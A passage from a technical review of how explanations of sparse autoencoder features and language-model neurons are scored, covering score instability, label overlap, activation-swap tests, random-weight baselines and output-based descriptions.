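| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Drawing new excerpts from the same text reorders features' simulation scores almost completely. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, so picking features by their score on a single draw is close to picking at random. Some of the variation between collections of text may reflect real differences, since a feature that responds to one kind of writing may rarely activate elsewhere. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

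The design of the sparse autoencoder mattered much less than these choices. It accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score, and that maximum was for detection on Apertus, where the collection of text accounted for 50%. The team concludes that differences between papers' scores may reflect how each paper ran its test rather than which autoencoder is better.

This weakens comparisons between individual features, or between numbers from different papers, more than comparisons between averages within one study. Much of the noise in individual scores cancels out in an average over hundreds of features. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of text. The ICC can also be low because the features are about equally easy to explain, which leaves few stable differences to find. The experiments used a single scorer and one layer of each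 model, so scores may be more or less stable in other set-ups.

The ETH team was most critical of fuzzing, which it called unreliable under every kind of variation and unsuitable for use on its own. Yet fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.69, in the study by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues. These results are hard to reconcile because, if the random error in a score is unrelated to the human ratings, the score's correlation with them cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A correlation of 0.69 therefore requires a reliability of at least 0.48, but the ETH team measured about 0.25 when only the wording changed.

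Small samples may explain part of the gap. The human study covered 81 explanations, and the 95% confidence interval for the wording result on Pythia runs from 0.03 to 0.50. The two teams also scored fuzzing differently. Paulo and colleagues used yes-or-no judgments on whole excerpts, while the ETH team calculated an AUROC over individual tokens, so the verdict on fuzzing may apply to one version more than to the method in general.

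### One label for many features

Even an accurate explanation with a stable score may not distinguish one feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. These features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features at 18 different places in the two models. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

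The experts were not trying to give every feature a unique label, so these numbers do not mean they did a poor job. Some "plural nouns" features have separate notes, such as "algebra contexts", that record a difference the label leaves out. McCann acknowledges that some of the overlap may be harmless, because a model may represent the same concept in several layers.

McCann argues that detection cannot reveal the problem, since two features with the same explanation and the same active excerpts must get the same score. That is true, but features with the same explanation are often active on different excerpts. If a feature responds only to plural nouns in algebra, the explanation "plural nouns" would score lower when the test includes inactive excerpts with plural nouns from other subjects.

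McCann proposes a discrimination score that chooses such negatives systematically. For each feature, the method finds other features that are often active on the same text, such as the eight most similar. For each neighbour, it takes several pairs of excerpts, one activating only the original feature and the other only the neighbour. A language model uses the explanation to estimate how likely each excerpt is to activate the original feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the excerpt that does activate it gets the higher estimate, so 0.5 is chance. The explanation "plural nouns" should score about 0.5 against another feature that it describes equally well. McCann has not yet run this test, which would take 32 comparisons per feature with eight neighbours and four pairs each.

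McCann also suggests dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the label, which takes less compute. The division would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even where the label is accurate, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" instead.

McCann expected labels written by language models to overlap even more than the experts' did. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this on 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B. It took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions in the model were least alike and calculated what share of them had explanations among the 10% most similar overall. If the two kinds of similarity were unrelated, that share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations, 6.7% for ones by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% for an explainer trained by the team.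 Overlap depends a lot on the explainer, and short descriptions can be more distinctive than Neuronpedia's defaults.

He and colleagues trained their explainer to prefer explanations that let another model write text that strongly activates the feature. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation was about web development and programming instructions, and a text written from it did not activate the feature at all. The new explanation named the Dart programming language, and a text written from it activated the feature more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records. On the layer of Llama used for the overlap test, 58% of sentences written from the new explanations strongly activated their feature, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's.

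Tests on generated text have the opposite bias to detection with random negatives. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that they tend to favour explanations that are too narrow. For example, the trained explainer describes another feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text full of such titles activates it strongly. But the text would also activate the feature strongly if it responded to "Hates" in any context.

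## Does a high score show what a neuron or feature does inside the model?

Apart from OpenAI's ablation score, all the scores described so far measure how well an explanation predicts when a unit is active. A unit could match its explanation perfectly even if the model doesn't use it, or uses it for something the explanation leaves out. Researchers therefore distinguish the information a unit encodes, which can be read from its activations, from the information the model uses, which affects what the model does next.

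Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example. A model stores the same number in two places but computes its output only from the second copy. The first copy tracks the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. A correct description of when the number is high would get a perfect simulation score for either copy. To tell the copies apart, an experimenter has to intervene, which means changing one of them while the model runs and watching the output.

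### High-scoring explanations on a stricter test

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons both ways, starting with activity. They picked 300 random neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence using each one. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

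Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the real explanations carry information about their neurons. But even though these explanations are among the best-scoring OpenAI produced, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the items that fit the explanations. Within this group, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1.

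Some of the errors suggest what the neurons respond to. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron is about as active on words such as "drastic" and "enormous". A "days of the week" neuron is also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and it is sometimes inactive on weekdays that don't follow "on". In most recall errors, though, the active words had no clear connection to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

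An explanation this inaccurate can score well because a top-and-random test has only five random excerpts. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", which gives a precision of 0.5. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only the random ones could expose the mistake. If a share *q* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random excerpts does is

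$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

For *q* = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. Even a detection test with 100 random inactive excerpts would include a "2001" only about 10% of the time.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active. This may make recall look too low, because the count includes weak activations that OpenAI did not claim to explain. If anything, it makes precision look too high, since a stricter threshold could only reduce the number of items fitting the explanation that count as active. The correlation of −0.1 doesn't show whether scores track accuracy over the full range, because all 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

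### Swapping activations between prompts

The second test is whether the model uses what the explanation describes. For example, suppose we run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record a neuron's activation. We then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year in a way the model uses for this task, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

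Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on groups of neurons with similar explanations, for example about numbers, verbs or places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital, and GPT-2 XL could do them all on the chosen inputs. For each task, they used 256 pairs of prompts and swapped a growing share of the neurons, from the top 1% by explanation score up to all of them. For comparison, they also swapped random neurons and the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test prompts.

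On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by explanation score changed the model's answer about as often as editing random ones. On tasks involving numbers, the chosen neurons changed the answer more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons that tracked the concept.

However, the neurons that tracked the concept were also chosen by activity alone, and they had strong effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the total effect. Activity on the relevant words can therefore be a good guide to which neurons the model uses, and at least part of the failure comes from the explanations and their scores.

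Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to explain. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron's activation changed the answer, and even the best-chosen groups needed hundreds of neurons to change it. If GPT-2 XL represents a number across hundreds of neurons, swapping any one of them may not change the answer, even when its explanation is correct.

### Models with random weights

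Another way to separate when a feature is active from how the model uses it is to explain the features of a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.

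| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Fully randomised | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | new random numbers each time a token appears | trained |

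Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, AUROC scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

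A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature separates the versions better. Let *p*ₖ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top excerpts, that falls on token *k*. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rises in later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. In the random versions, it stays low, and many features respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Entropy was also consistently high in the control, whose features are active on scattered tokens with no pattern, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. But only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores.

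One reply is that a random network still preserves real structure in text. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, except in the control, so a rare word remains a rare and recognisable pattern. Heap and colleagues show why random weights need not destroy such patterns. If an input **x** is a sparse mixture **Dz** plus noise, where **z** lists a few active concepts and **D** holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix **W** gives **WDz** plus noise. The same concepts are active in different directions, so a sparse autoencoder may still find them.

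This is a good defence of the scores as tests of when a feature is active. "The word 'papers'" can be a correct explanation of a feature in a random network, and it should score well. But the network predicts text very badly, so the feature is not evidence that it has learned to do anything. Heap and colleagues claim that an average fuzzing score cannot rule out that features from trained models are equally uninformative, not that they are.

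In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but randomised part of the autoencoder. In different versions, they fixed the features' directions at random values, let those directions move only slightly from random values, or fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72, so even a test based on interventions can fail to distinguish the two.

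The parts that remained trainable may explain much of this, because they can adapt to the random parts. Scores do fall when the whole autoencoder is random. Paulo and colleagues measured a median fuzzing score of 0.55 for such features, compared with 0.76 for trained ones.

### Scoring a feature's effect on the output

Paulo and colleagues also proposed a score for explanations of what a feature does to the model's output. They boost the feature, and the explainer reads which next tokens become more likely and describes the effect. The subject model then continues some new prompts with and without the boost. The score is how much more likely the explanation seems to a scorer after it reads the boosted text:

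$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *z* is the explanation, *i* is a continuation written with the boost, and *g* is one written without it. If the scorer gives the explanation "reputation" a probability of 0.2% after normal text and 1% after boosted text, the difference in log probability is log 5, or about 1.6.

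The strength of the boost has to be the same for every feature. With a strong enough boost, the model produces much the same output whatever the prompt, and that is easy to describe even if the feature has no clear role in normal use. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal and boosted next-token probabilities, which grows as they move apart:

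$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

They adjust each feature's boost until σ is within about 10% of a chosen value.

Intervention scores are useful because some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Boosting one feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the text that activates the feature has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. In that layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The pattern was weaker in other layers. Intervention scores were lower for random directions and for explanations shuffled between features.

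Each feature had one explanation of its inputs, graded by fuzzing, and another of its effects, graded by intervention. The negative correlation means that features whose inputs were easier to explain tended to have effects that were harder to explain. It does not mean that explanations with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects.

### Describing inputs and outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested the same descriptions against both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In their input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five that do not, and the description passes if the fitting sentences activate the feature more on average. In their output test, a judge reads three sets of text written by the subject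 model, one with the feature boosted and one with each of two random features boosted, and picks the set that matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

"Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions" compared the usual descriptions, written from activating excerpts, with two kinds written from a feature's effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final layer into token scores, then gives the explainer the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange boosts the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods need far less computation than searching a large body of text for activating excerpts.

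The usual descriptions of activity did better than output-based descriptions on the input test and worse on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 2B features, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj. The usual descriptions therefore give some information about effects, but less than descriptions written for that purpose. Choosing descriptions by simulation score raised the pass rate on the input test from 86% to 90% for neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, but output-based descriptions still did better on the output test. Combining evidence from activity and outputs generally gave the best results on both tests.

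One feature is active in text about business and competition, and boosting it promotes words about war. Together, these two facts suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. For 100 features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand a description of the input that activates the feature with a description of the output it promotes. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23% the two descriptions covered different aspects that fit together, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. The method does not capture features that no words in the model's vocabulary express well, such as those that track position in a text.

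*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presented DAFI, an AI agent that writes and scores separate descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs, plus a third that connects them. The input score combines how often prompts that fit the description activate the feature with how often closely related prompts that should not activate it leave it inactive. Using closely related prompts addresses the problem of random negatives. The output score is the share of the boosted tokens' total increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens it wrongly includes.

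On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. On outputs, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The comparison favours DAFI because it can revise its descriptions up to ten times using the same scores used to evaluate them. DAFI also uses about 760,000 tokens of model text per feature, over 150 times as many as TokenChange.

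Liu and colleagues then looked at 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed. In 70.7% of them, the two descriptions did not have the same meaning. A feature for construction materials that promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as having the same meaning in both. In 7% of the 215, the meanings had no established connection, as with a feature that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry". In the other 63.7%, the meanings were different but related, as with a feature that is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A reader who knew only that a feature responds to tourism might well guess that it promotes holiday destinations, so input descriptions would mislead readers less often than 70.7% of the time.

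### Predicting interventions from activity data

More data about activity would not necessarily show what a feature does. Guo and colleagues prove that such data do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention, even when they include the model's outputs. Natural prompts show how the output responds to the combinations of activations they produce, but an intervention can create a combination that no natural prompt produces.

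The proof adds a term to the function *F* that turns activations into an output:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

Here *x*₁ is one observed set of activations and ζ is a vector at right angles to all the differences between observed activations. The added term is zero on every natural prompt, so *F* and *F*ζ fit the data equally well. But if an intervention moves the activations by **u** on average, its predicted effect changes by ζ·**u**. If **u** lies partly outside the span of the observed differences, we can choose ζ to make this change any size, positive or negative. Ruling that out requires further assumptions about the model or an inspection of its internals.

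Guo and colleagues study how to select features for interventions rather than how to explain them. The limit they prove also applies to explanations written and scored from activations alone, because these use even less information than the proof allows.

Anyone with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues found that, in four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer in 91–97% of cases. A regression of the output on the feature's activity predicted this correctly in 17–35% of cases. That figure is low partly because the regression used only activity on the last token, where many of the features are never active, and the researchers counted a prediction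 of no change as wrong. Gradients became unreliable for most features when the researchers boosted those features to five times their highest observed activation.

Even a successful intervention does not prove that the model normally produces its answer that way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which swapping activations along one direction changes a model's answer through a route that was inactive before the swap. An intervention can also miss a feature that the model uses, because the model may give the same answer without it if other parts carry the same information. Some of the neurons in Huang and colleagues' swaps may have failed for this reason.
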